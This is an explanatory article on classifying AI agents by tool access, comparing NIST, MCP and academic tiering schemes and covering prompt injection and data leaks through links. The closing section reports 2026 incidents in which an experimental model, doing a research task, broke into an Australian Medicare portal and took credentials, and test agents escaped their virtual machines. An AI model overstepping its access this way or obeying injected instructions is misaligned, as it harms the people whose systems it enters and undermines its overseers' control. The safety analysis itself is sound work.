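# Tiers of tool access as a way to define autonomous AI agents

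## Tools, permissions and what makes an AI system an agent

An AI agent is a software system that works towards a goal over several steps, taking actions such as running a program or sending an email. Most of today's agents are built around a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text. The model can draft an email on its own, but to send one it needs a tool, which is a function outside the model that other software runs when the model outputs a request for it. The software that runs the tool and returns the result to the model is called the scaffold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on advanced AI, lists memory, web browsers and a computer interface among the tools that agents now have.

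One way to classify AI systems is to sort them into tiers by what their tools can affect. A system that can only look things up goes in a low tier, and one that can spend money goes in a high tier. This is practical because an operator can list a system's tools before switching it on, whereas it is hard to promise how the model will behave. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), a white paper from OpenAI, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues conceded that a developer cannot guarantee how its model will behave once other firms build on it.

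### The tool-call loop

A user might ask a system to plan and book a three-day trip to Paris for under 900 euros. Early on, the system would need a weather report. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for software developers, uses nearly the same case as its worked example. The exchange between model and scaffold runs as follows.

1. The scaffold sends the model the user's question and a list of tools. Each entry on the list has a name (here get_weather), a description and the arguments that the tool takes (here a location).
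2. The model writes a structured request instead of an answer. It consists of the tool's name and the argument "Paris".
3. The scaffold checks the request against the tools it has and runs the code behind the matching one.
4. The scaffold sends the result, say 25 degrees, back to the model along with everything that came before.
5. The model writes its answer, or it writes another request and the loop goes round again.

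A model's request to use a tool is a few lines of text, which has no effect outside the model until other software acts on it. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for Claude, states that "The model never runs anything on its own." AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells customers the same about the models on its Bedrock service.

OpenAI's sample code includes a tool for sending email. When the model calls it, the program prints the recipient and message on the developer's screen, sends nothing, and returns the status "sent". The model would receive the same text if the program had sent the email. According to Anthropic, a model receives only the tool's description and the result of the call, not the code that runs in between, so it has no other evidence of whether the email went out.

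Whoever runs the scaffold decides what the model can affect. The same model can give harmless travel advice in one product and have access to a bank account in another. Application developers run most tools, but for web search, page fetching and code execution, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, and the model may search several times before the developer's program receives any response. Shavit and colleagues use the term "system deployer" for the party that builds the system around the model and routes its calls to tools. In their example of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI and an outside developer share that role. OpenAI connects the model to a code execution environment, and the developer supplies the user interface and the email template.

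A model writes requests and a scaffold runs them, but this separation offers little protection if the scaffold runs every request as soon as it arrives and checks only the tool's name. A system's autonomy is how far it works without human direction or approval, and it is separate from the tools the system has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) calls autonomy a "design decision".

### What a system can reach

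A system's action space is everything it can do in its surroundings with the tools, accounts and network access it has. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), an early method for getting language models to alternate between reasoning and tool use, formalizes this idea. At each step t, the agent receives an observation o_t and takes an action a_t from a set A, based on the context c_t, the record of all observations and actions so far. *ReAct* then enlarges the set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An element of L is a "thought", a passage of reasoning that the model writes before its next move. A thought enters the context and can change what the model does later, but it does not affect the environment, so it produces no observation.

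In the question-answering experiments, the set A contained three actions: search Wikipedia for an entry, find a phrase on the page, and finish with an answer. However good its reasoning, the system could only read Wikipedia and reply.

In commercial systems, however, a list of tools is not enough to determine what the system can access. Access also depends on credentials: the passwords, keys or logged-in sessions that let a program act on an account. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, gives the example of ChatGPT and a user's files on Google Drive. ChatGPT can reach the files through a dedicated Drive tool, through a web browser if the user supplies the Google login, or through a code execution tool if the user supplies access tokens. Without credentials, the browser can't get past Google's login page.

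Permission is what someone has directly allowed a system to do, such as send email from the user's address. Authority is wider and covers everything the system can bring about, including through other programs and people. If a hotel clerk reads the system's email and cancels a reservation, the cancellation lies within the system's authority even though nobody gave it permission to cancel anything. Shavit and colleagues had this difference in mind when they warned that an agent might email a person and persuade them to do something the agent itself is not permitted to do.

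A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program's effects inside it, so that a script that wipes the sandbox's disk leaves the user's laptop unchanged. Many useful programs, such as a script that fetches today's exchange rate, need outbound network access, which is permission to send requests to machines outside the sandbox. Shavit and colleagues recommended both sandboxes and tight network controls, though they already doubted in 2023 that existing sandboxes would contain very capable agents.

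Outsiders can also cause harm through prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads as if its user had given them. A hotel's web page might contain an instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. As Stein points out, this can do damage only if the system has a tool to read the page and a tool to carry out the instruction. A system that can read the page but cannot send anything will at worst give its user a strange answer.

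That example depends on the difference between a read-only tool, which fetches information and is meant to change nothing, and an action tool, which changes something outside the model, such as a file, an account or a bank balance. Tools also differ in how much they let the model do. A function that refunds one train ticket does only that, while a general-purpose tool, such as a code interpreter, a web browser or a whole computer, gives the model an unrestricted environment in which it can attempt almost anything.

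Stein, who works at the UK government's AI Security Institute, has tried to measure which kinds people use. He collected 177,436 tools published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024 that many AI systems use to connect to tools. He estimates that action tools grew from 27% of all tool use that month to 65% in February 2026, mainly because of general-purpose tools that control a browser or a computer. The estimates are based on how often public tools were downloaded, not how often they were called, so they are better evidence that the share of action tools grew than of the exact percentages.

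### Acting on an environment

*Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of Russell and Norvig's (1995) AI textbook, gave the classic definition of an agent as anything that can be viewed as "perceiving its environment through sensors and ...". A person's eyes and a robot's cameras are sensors, while hands and motors are effectors. The chapter also divided the agent into a program, which chooses actions, and an architecture, which passes those choices to the effectors. This division fits present systems rather well. The model serves as the program and the scaffold handles much of what the architecture does, while a search tool serves as a sensor and a payment tool as an effector.

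Russell and Norvig's definition is broad. They counted a clock as a simple agent, and also a calculator's square-root function, since displaying a number is an action. By that standard, a chatbot with no tools would be an agent too. They accepted this because they meant the concept to help analyse systems and said that it does not divide the world into agents and non-agents.

Shavit and colleagues use a stricter definition, which excludes a clock. Agentic AI systems must have "the ability to take actions which consistently contribute towards achieving goals" over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. They also set no sharp cutoff, and treat "agenticness" as a matter of degree with four components: how complex the goals are, how complex the environment is, how well the system adapts, and how much it can achieve with little human supervision. They count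 the use of multiple external tools as one mark of a complex environment, and add that code execution helps a model work independently and that browsing helps it adapt.

Definitions of AI agents share the idea of action, but little else. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science, dating from 1995 to 2024. Six explicitly mention acting or taking actions. The seventh describes simulated people, but they also act, for example by cooking breakfast and heading to work. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found that the term still has no standard definition and that even the leading companies emphasize different things. OpenAI writes of systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition centers on a model that directs its own processes and tool use.

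Tool access looks like a natural dividing line between agents and other AI systems because the definitions of an agent require action on an environment, and a language model needs a tool to do more than reply. Anyone who can inspect the scaffold can also see which tools it offers, whereas adaptability and the complexity of goals have to be tested, and the tests are disputed.

### Five tiers and one trip

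Experts at a workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) came up with seven ways to sort tools. The order below is based on what the tools can affect. Most of the example tools come from NIST's account of the workshop, *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* (2025).

| Tier | Example tools | What a call is meant to be able to change |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only search | Internet search, internal database | Nothing outside the model |
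| Sandboxed code execution | Code interpreter in a sandbox | Files inside the sandbox |
| Control of files and computers | File operations, website interaction, computer use | The user's files, settings and logged-in accounts |
| External messages | Email, social media, phone calls | What other people know and do |
| Payments | Wallet, bank transfer | Who holds the money |

With read-only search, the system planning the Paris trip can compare trains, read hotel reviews and look up museum opening hours. The user gets a written itinerary and does all the booking. If the system gets the Louvre's closing day wrong, the user may still notice before leaving.

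Sandboxed code execution lets the system write and run a short program that combines every train with every hotel, removes the combinations that cost more than 900 euros, and puts the rest in a spreadsheet. A mistake in the program produces a wrong total but doesn't change the user's own files or accounts.

Once the system controls files and computers, it can act on things that belong to the user. It blocks out three days in the calendar, saves the itinerary to the user's disk, and fills in the hotel's booking form in a browser where the user is already logged in. It might also overwrite a dentist's appointment, and the user might not find out until after missing it.

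Tools for sending external messages let the system contact people other than the user. The system writes to the hotel to ask about late check-in and tells a colleague that the user will be away. If the email to the colleague gives a wrong date, the user can send a correction but cannot unsend the original, and the colleague may already have moved a meeting.

With payment tools, the system can pay for the train and the hotel itself. If the fare is non-refundable, the money is lost even if the dates are wrong. Shavit and colleagues imagined a worse case, in which a user asks an assistant to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. They list four parties who could have prevented this. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval before any action,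 the user could have not given the assistant the power to make purchases, and the airline could have required a human's consent. The last three remedies leave the model unchanged and instead control who may spend money and with whose approval. Requiring approval works less well when users must approve many actions quickly, because they give less thought to each.

Little of this is hypothetical any more. NIST now counts managing email and shopping for goods among the things that agents can do.

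Whether the order of tiers is useful depends on two questions. The first is which boundaries between tiers matter, because one added tool can greatly increase the harm a system can do while another mostly saves the user some typing. The second is whether the order still holds for general-purpose tools. The browser that filled in the hotel's booking form could also have sent the hotel a message through its contact page, and it could have paid if the site had the user's card on file.

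## How published schemes sort tools into tiers

Almost every published scheme first sorts tools by whether they can change anything outside the model. This is enough to classify simple cases such as a timetable lookup or a bank transfer, but it helps little with a code interpreter, a browser or a database. For those, the schemes use further tests, which often give conflicting results.

### What a tool does and where it does it

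The NIST workshop on agent tools brought together about 140 experts in January 2025, and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the lessons that August. The participants considered sorting tools by function, access, risk, reliability, how easily someone can monitor their effects, and how much discretion the agent has in using them. They did not settle on one taxonomy, and CAISI worked out two, one for function and one for access.

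The functional taxonomy has three groups. Perception tools, such as internet search, an internal database or voice input, give the model information about its environment. Reasoning tools, such as a calculator, a simulation or a memory store, help it work things out. Action tools directly affect the environment and come in seven types: authentication, computer use, running code, software extensions such as a calendar, physical extensions such as a robotic arm, human interaction such as phone calls, and interaction with other agents.

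This is easy to apply but gives a very coarse order. Of the five tiers in the Paris example, read-only search counts as perception and the other four count as action, so a sandboxed code interpreter that can change only its own files is in the same group as a wallet. A calculator is a reasoning tool, but a code interpreter is an action tool even if the model uses it only to add up hotel bills. CAISI offered the taxonomy as a shared vocabulary for describing what a system can do, and noted that tools within one category may be more or less constrained. For example, a search tool might filter its results to reduce the risk of prompt injection.

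The access taxonomy sorts tools by what they are permitted to do (only read, write within limits, or write freely) and by whether the system works in a trusted environment. It does not sort them by function. Trusted environments include a collection of documents that a company has checked, but not the open internet.

| Environment | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Answering from a chosen set of documents | Using one application through its interface | Coding agent in a trusted repository |
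| Untrusted | Deep research | Browser use | Computer use |

A tool's column depends partly on its setup. Code execution could write almost anything, but many developers restrict it, and a restricted version belongs in the middle column.

The grid gives only a partial order. If writing is riskier than reading and an untrusted environment is riskier than a trusted one, one system clearly ranks above another only if it is at least as risky on both counts. Computer use ranks above everything else. But a deep-research system, which reads many web pages and writes a report, has a riskier environment than a coding agent in a trusted repository, while the coding agent has wider permissions, so neither ranks above the other. The same problem arises between deep research and the use of a single trusted application, and between browser use and the coding agent. Anyone who wants a single list of tiers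 has to decide whether permissions or environment matters more, and CAISI leaves that choice to them.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate an agent's efficacy, its ability to perceive and causally affect its environment, on a single scale from E.0 to E.5. The rating depends on how much impact the agent can have (observation only, constrained, intermediate or comprehensive) and on the type of environment. A simulated environment has controlled boundaries and can often be reset. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output and act on it. In a physical environment, it can affect tangible objects directly.

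An agent that can only observe scores E.0 in every environment. Every other score is the agent's degree of impact, from 1 (constrained) to 3 (comprehensive), plus the number for its environment, from 1 (simulated) to 3 (physical), minus 1. An agent with constrained impact in a physical environment scores 1 + 3 − 1 = 3, or E.3, as does an agent with comprehensive impact in a simulated one.

The degree of impact is the harder of the two to judge. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring it by "empowerment", the capacity of an agent's actions to influence what it later perceives. On a scale from 0 to 1, constrained impact lies below 0.33 and comprehensive impact starts at 0.67. But they base their ratings of four real systems on descriptions and report no empowerment values. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, gets E.1, ChatGPT-3.5 without tools gets E.2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with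 tools gets E.3 and a Waymo self-driving car gets E.4. They call the matrix a heuristic and say that accounting for speed, scale and reversibility could improve it.

### Who attaches the label

The access taxonomy and the efficacy matrix require someone to study each system and its surroundings. MCP lets the publisher of a tool label it instead. Since March 2025, MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to AI systems, have been able to attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. The client, the application that connects the model to the server, can use these hints to decide whether to ask the user before calling a tool.

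| Hint | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| Destructive | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| Open-world | It deals with an unpredictable set of outside entities | True |

The C# documentation for the Model Context Protocol gives web search as an example of an open world and memory access as a closed one. In the Paris example, a tool that looks up trains is read-only and open-world. A tool that adds a calendar entry is neither read-only nor destructive, and it isn't idempotent if a second call creates a second entry. Cancelling a hotel booking is destructive but idempotent, since cancelling it again changes nothing. The protocol does not rank these combinations of properties, so client developers who want tiers have to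 define them.

If the publisher leaves out all four hints, the client should assume by default that the tool can destroy things, that repeating a call may do further damage, and that the tool reaches outside entities. According to a review of the hints on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, many servers provide no hints, and clients differ in how strictly they follow the defaults.

Publishers can also get a label wrong or lie. The July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A reference page for programmers, Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, goes further and prohibits clients from basing decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers.

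This severely limits what the hints can do. According to the Model Context Protocol review, co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers wondered during the original discussion how a client could use a flag it could not trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The designers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. A malicious server can still mark a tool as read-only and then use it to delete the user's files. The review recommends network controls or a sandbox to guarantee that a tool cannot send data out.

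Hints are more useful inside a company that runs both the servers and the clients, because it can check its own labels. Even there, each label describes only one tool. A tool that searches a user's email may be correctly labeled read-only, but it becomes much riskier when the same session includes a tool that can send the contents elsewhere. Five proposals for new annotations or related features were open in March 2026, and the Model Context Protocol interest group that reviews such proposals now lists six. One open question is whether some labels should change while a system is running.

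OpenAI's guide to building agents advises developers to rate each tool themselves as low, medium or high risk, based on factors such as whether the tool can change data, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. A high rating can trigger an extra check or send the decision to a person. The guide gives no formula for combining the factors, so two careful developers could give different ratings to a tool that issues small, irreversible refunds.

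*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) uses the same three ratings with a more explicit rule. The ratings serve as labels for training a classifier that estimates, from a model's internal state, how risky its next tool call will be. Lookups are mostly low risk, creating or changing something within limits is medium, and logging in, sending messages to outsiders and dangerous execution are high. The paper assigns ratings by matching groups of keywords, which is fast and repeatable but will misjudge a tool with a misleading name.

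*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates whole systems that organisations build for themselves. It scores each system from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. For action authority, a system that only reads or advises scores 1, one that creates or modifies content scores 2, and one that can execute full transactions scores 3. Other dimensions include reversibility, the number of systems within reach and the routes by which data can leave. A 3 on any dimension puts the system in the highest of three tiers.

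This prevents an average from hiding a serious risk, but it puts many systems in the top tier. A public help assistant that can only search a company's manuals scores 1 for action authority but 3 for the scale of potential harm, because it is public-facing. It ends up in the same tier as a system that can move money. Liu and colleagues also calculate the average score, which they say helps to separate low from medium risk. The average never does this under their published rule, because a system is low risk only if every score is 1, and a single 2 is enough for medium and a single 3 for high.

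Read access can also be high risk. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, sorts 15 permissions at a fictional software company, each tied to a credential that the company could issue or withhold. Permission to read a database counts as high risk, like permission to send external email, because an agent that can read customer records can also leak them. The same database tool would count as perception in CAISI's functional taxonomy and most likely as low risk under Tatsat and Shater's rule. Noyan also bars any agent that can read the database from sending external email or making web requests, a restriction on combinations that labels on single tools cannot express.

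### Sorting 177,436 tools

Stein applied the functional taxonomy on a large scale, which shows both what people install and how reliably anyone can label it. He searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, for projects that mention "mcp server" and have at least one star from another user. He added servers from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, for a total of 73,338 candidates. He then removed duplicates and projects without clearly defined tools, and used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to remove projects that weren't servers. This left 19,388 servers, which together offered the 177,436 tools.

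The same model then sorted each tool into perception, reasoning or action, based on the tool's name, description and accepted inputs, and a summary of the server. It never ran the tools, so the labels depend on what publishers wrote about them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified generality for each server as a whole, because the tools on one server usually work in the same environment. Browser automation, computer control and unrestricted file access count as general-purpose. A connection to a single service such as Stripe, or to an internal database, counts as narrow.

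To estimate use, Stein matched 3,854 of the servers, which held 42,498 of the tools, to monthly download figures from NPM and PyPI, two public libraries from which programmers install software. Perception tools, many of them narrow tools for looking things up, made up 50.6% of all published tools but 31.7% of downloads, while action tools made up 36.0% of tools and 64.8% of downloads. The gap was wider for general-purpose tools, at 14.3% of tools and 45.4% of downloads. A large share of the action tools that developers install most often give access to a whole browser or computer.

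Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads overall, and from 21% to 71% among servers published by registered companies. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of all downloads. Nearly all general-purpose server downloads (94%) also included the ability to act, while 95% of downloaded perception tools worked in narrow environments.

Tools for software development and other IT work make up 67% of published tools, and the servers that mainly offer them account for 90% of server downloads. Stein also estimated the stakes of action tools, using a US survey in which workers rate how much their decisions affect other people, money or reputation. Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations such as systems administration, though finance has more high-stakes tools than expected from the general pattern.

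The number of public tools rose from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026, too fast for people to label them all by hand. Stein found signs that AI had helped write 6% of the new servers at the start of that period and 62% at the end.

Downloads measure installations unevenly and don't count tool calls. A developer who sets up a coding agent on a fresh virtual machine every day may add a download each time, while a connector already built into a chatbot adds none. Stein also treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so installing a server with twenty tools counts twenty times as much in the tool figures as installing a server with one. As a check, he looked at Smithery's usage counts, which include servers that run remotely. IT tools accounted for about 80% of use there, compared with 90% in the download data, so the download data leans somewhat towards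 developers. He warns that downloads may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

People with master's or doctoral degrees in machine learning then labelled samples of 100 tools or servers without seeing the model's answers. Fourteen validators agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether the label should be perception, reasoning or action, and six agreed with it 72% of the time on generality. The two classifications differ greatly in reliability, even though these percentages are fairly close.

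Raw agreement can look high because one label is common. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several people, corrects for this. Its formula is κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement that random labelling in the same proportions would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Stein reports a kappa of 0.7 for perception, reasoning or action but 0.3 for generality.

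A rough comparison shows that the generality label is weak. The model classed about 21% of published servers as general-purpose, so on a sample with the same mix, a person who always answered "narrow" would agree with the model about 79% of the time. The experts, who read the descriptions, agreed with it 72% of the time.

If a company or a regulator required human approval for every general-purpose tool, competent reviewers would often disagree about whether the rule covered a given server, and a publisher could look for a reviewer who called it narrow. For example, the Model Context Protocol specification describes a tool that runs SQL, the standard language for working with databases, on a Google database. A reviewer could call this tool narrow because the database is a single, well-defined environment, but the tool accepts any query, and with the right credentials a query can read one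 row or delete a whole table.

The 45.4% figure depends on the same unreliable label. It is probably more reliable than a kappa of 0.3 suggests, because much of the growth comes from widely installed browser-control tools, such as Microsoft's Playwright, which are easy to classify. Errors on individual tools matter more for a legal or company rule, which has to classify each tool correctly.

A rule can avoid the problem by listing specific permissions. On a sample of 60 tasks, Noyan compared a language model's labels for the permissions each task needed with an expert's, and found a kappa of 0.917 before the two sides resolved any disagreements. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks were synthetic, Noyan used Cohen's kappa (a version for two raters), and the question was easier. It is much clearer whether a task requires reading a Slack channel than whether an environment is "unconstrained",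 which is a good reason to write rules about permissions.

### Five systems under three schemes

The table below classifies five systems by function, access and efficacy. The chatbot can only search the web, and the code interpreter has no outbound network access. The computer-use agent controls the mouse and keyboard of a machine connected to the internet. CAISI places deep research, the coding agent and computer use in its own access grid. The other entries are based on the published definitions.

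| System | Function | Access | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with search | Perception | Read only, untrusted | E.0 or E.2 |
| Offline code interpreter | Action | Constrained write, trusted | E.1 to E.3 |
| Deep-research system | Perception | Read only, untrusted | E.0 or E.2 |
| Coding agent | Action | Write, trusted | About E.3, no clear environment |
| Computer-use agent | Action | Write, untrusted | About E.3, no clear environment |

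Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix and examples suggest different efficacy levels for a chatbot with a search tool. The matrix suggests E.0, because a search tool only observes. But they rated ChatGPT-3.5 E.2 without any tools, reasoning that its replies influence what people think and decide. If replies count, adding search to a chatbot need not change its level.

The schemes also rank the chatbot and the offline interpreter differently. If action ranks above perception, the interpreter belongs in the higher tier. The access grid cannot rank them, because the interpreter has wider permissions but the chatbot has the less trusted environment. The efficacy matrix can put the interpreter lower, at E.1, because its effects stay in a resettable sandbox while the chatbot's answers reach a person. But an assessor who emphasizes the interpreter's complete control of its sandbox could give it E.3.

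All three schemes put the deep-research system in the same tier as the chatbot with search. The two differ mainly in autonomy, meaning how long they work and how many searches they make before a person sees the result. Similarly, a coding agent's permission mode determines which steps need the user's approval. Changing it can greatly alter how closely a person supervises the agent without changing any label in the table.

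The coding agent and the computer-use agent differ only in access, and only while the repository is trustworthy. If the coding agent starts installing software from unknown sources, it belongs in the same cell as the computer-use agent.

Neither of these agents has a clear place in the efficacy matrix, because both can act directly on live digital systems. A bank's customer database, for example, isn't a simulation, since changes to it affect real money and nobody can reset it without consequences. It isn't mediated if an agent can change a balance with no person in between. It also doesn't fit the definition of a physical environment, which concerns tangible objects. An agent with intermediate impact on the database would score E.2 if an assessor classed the database as simulated, E.3 if mediated and E.4 if physical.

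Kasirzadeh and Gabriel met this difficulty when they rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. They gave it E.3 because, in their description, it acts mainly in a mediated environment but can shape the world more directly through computer operations. They introduce efficacy by contrasting an AI adviser that recommends trades with an AI system that executes trades worth millions. The mediated column covers the adviser, but the trading system has no column of its own. They compare environments by how long changes persist, whether someone can reverse them and how they affect other people. By those criteria, a bank's database belongs much closer to the physical world than to a simulation. A separate column for live digital systems would close the gap and cover most of the agents people now build, since so many work on software, websites and online accounts.

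## Read-only search and retrieval

The system planning the Paris trip can use a read-only tool to look up the Louvre's opening hours, but not to change them. The term "read-only" covers only changes at the source. Each request still sends information to the museum's web server, and the fetched page can affect the model's behavior, and both can cause problems.

### Three kinds of read access

The simplest search tool reads from a fixed collection of documents. A travel agency might load its guidebooks and hotel contracts into a database. When a customer asks a question, software finds matching passages and adds them to the model's context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The request stays on machines the agency owns or rents, and the agency chooses which documents to include.

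A search index covers far more. The search provider builds it in advance with a crawler, a program that visits web pages and records what is on them. The model's query goes to these stored records, so the museum never learns of it. However, anyone can publish a web page, so nobody has vouched for the contents.

In a live request, the tool contacts the server at a web address and returns whatever the server sends back. This is the only kind of read that can show whether a hotel still has a room tonight, and the only kind that sends a message to a computer run by an outside party.

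| Source | Who receives the request | Who wrote the material | What the request can change there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed collection | The operator | Authors the operator chose | Nothing |
| Provider's index | The search provider | Anyone with a web page | Nothing on the sites it covers |
| Live web address | Whoever runs that server | Anyone with a web page | Whatever the server allows |

NIST's access grid does not separate stored copies of web pages from live requests. Commercial products can also mix the two. For a "web search", a chatbot may query an index, pick a result and then open that page live.

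### Safe requests

Live requests use HTTP, the protocol by which browsers and web servers exchange messages. Each request specifies a method. GET requests a page, POST submits data such as a completed form, and DELETE requests that something be removed from the server. The current standard, RFC 9110, classes GET and a few other methods as "safe". Infusionsoft's *HTTP Methods*, a guide for programmers, restates the definition of a safe method as one that is essentially read-only, where the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server.

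A client that sends a "safe" HTTP request, such as GET, asks only to read, but the server may still change something. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, notes that servers can log safe requests or keep statistics on them, which is usually harmless. But according to redirect.li, another reference site, nothing forces a server to treat GET as read-only, and developers often make the mistake of letting safe requests cause changes. Suppose a small hotel's website cancels a booking whenever anyone opens a certain link. If an agent opens that link, its tool sends an ordinary GET request and logs it as a read, even though the request cancelled the user's booking.

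Some websites also use POST for long or complicated searches that change nothing. The Internet Engineering Task Force's draft standard *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025) proposes a new method for such searches. QUERY is defined as safe, like GET, but carries its search terms in the body of the request, like POST. An operator who allowed an agent only safe methods would block harmless searches that use POST but still let through the hotel's badly built link.

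QUERY also shows that safety in this sense is separate from privacy. A request can send a page of the user's personal details to a stranger's server and still count as safe under the standard, as long as the client doesn't request any change on the server.

### Addresses that carry data

A plain GET request can also disclose information, because the address can contain it. OpenAI gives ChatGPT users the example of a link to a car search service that includes the user's location. The location makes the results more useful, but it also tells the service where the user lives, in this case London. Most people would accept this disclosure for better results if they noticed it.

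OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how an agent can leak private data just by opening a link. An attacker uses prompt injection to get the model to open an address that includes something private, such as the user's email address or the title of a document. Websites commonly log requested addresses, so the attacker only has to read the log. The user may see nothing, since the request might load an image in the background.

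OpenAI first considered letting agents open links only to well-known sites, but gave two reasons why this falls short. Many legitimate sites forward visitors to other sites, so a check on the first site can miss the final destination. A strict list would also produce so many false alarms that people would learn to click through them.

The company instead checks whether the exact address is in its index of public addresses, which is compiled by a crawler that has no access to conversations or accounts. If it is, the agent can load the address automatically. If it isn't, the system either tells the agent to try another website or warns the user and waits for a decision. An address that was already public is much less likely to contain a secret from a conversation.

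OpenAI calls this mechanism Safe Url and applies it to page visits in Atlas, its web browser, and to page visits and searches in Deep Research. Including searches is sensible because a query also sends information to the search provider.

OpenAI claims only that the check prevents quiet leaks through the web address. Some information can still escape that way, since an agent's choice of one public page over another can reveal something about what its user wants. Some of the most useful requests are also the most likely to fail the check. A crawler has probably recorded the Louvre's page of opening hours, but it is much less likely to have recorded the results page for two adults travelling from Lyon on a particular Friday.

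In October 2026, OpenAI adopted a stricter rule for training its most advanced models. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that these models now train without live internet access, and that most evaluation doesn't need it either. The agents still use browsers, computer-use tools and code environments, but on an "offline world" of indexed and cached pages. A list of tools could describe the browser the same way whether it makes live requests or reads stored copies.

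The Greek technology site InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) that Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. It also reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, and doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI's stored copy of the web is less drastic, but it depends on the isolation working. Engadget reports that OpenAI's test agents found flaws that let them escape the virtual machines meant to hold them, and that the company has since fixed those flaws.

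The training rule does not determine what access agents have in products. For example, a travel assistant would be of little use for booking trips if it could see only last month's copy of a booking site.

### Pages that carry instructions

Whatever a search tool returns goes into the model's context, including any instructions an attacker has hidden in a page. A provider's index offers little protection, because a crawler may store the hidden instructions with the rest of the page. OpenAI says that an address can also pass its link check and still lead to a page with harmful instructions.

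A fixed collection is safer to the extent that someone has read what is in it. The travel agency's hotel contracts are a reasonable example, but its customer service inbox is not, even if the messages are stored on the agency's own server, because any stranger can write to it.

As Stein noted, the damage a hidden instruction can do depends on the system's other tools, and live requests count as one. If a page of hotel reviews contains a hidden instruction to send the traveller's passport number to an attacker, a system that reads only stored pages cannot do so, but one that can make live requests could include the number in the address of a page it requests. Some security rules therefore restrict combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, even if each tool looks harmless by itself.

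In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI made a similar point about the Atlas agent, which reads web pages and also clicks and types in the user's own browser. The company expects the agent to attract more attacks because it can do more. The part of the system that reads the page might be identical to the one in a simple chatbot.

Retrieved pages can also mislead a model when no attacker is involved. If the search index holds an old copy of a museum's website, the model may give the user outdated opening hours, and the user may arrive when the museum is closed.

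### Three research tasks in 2026

Several incidents in the summer of 2026 began with agents looking for facts. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI reviewed earlier training and evaluation runs and found some of these incidents. They differ a good deal in what the agents did and in how much anyone has confirmed, though news reports often grouped them together.

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an experimental OpenAI model was trying to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model was for internal use only and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It struggled to find the figure and discovered a way to gain non-public access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for aggregate data from Australia's public health insurance system. It ran commands there,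 retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of the company's later statement.

OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". Still, The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* describes the hack as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

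OpenAI's statement does not list the model's tools. The model could evidently reach live websites, because the company says it has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and now supplies cached content. Whether the model used a search tool, a browser, a code interpreter or some combination is not public, so the incident does not prove that a search tool alone can break into a server. It does show that the purpose of a request does little to limit its effects. The task required only reading, but the model was able to leave files on a government computer because that computer had a weakness. Nobody could have predicted this from a list of the agent's tools.

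The official accounts also changed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, quotes an email OpenAI sent on 10 September to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. In it, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to credentials. But the statement of 29 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. It remains unclear what those credentials were for and whether they would have worked anywhere else.

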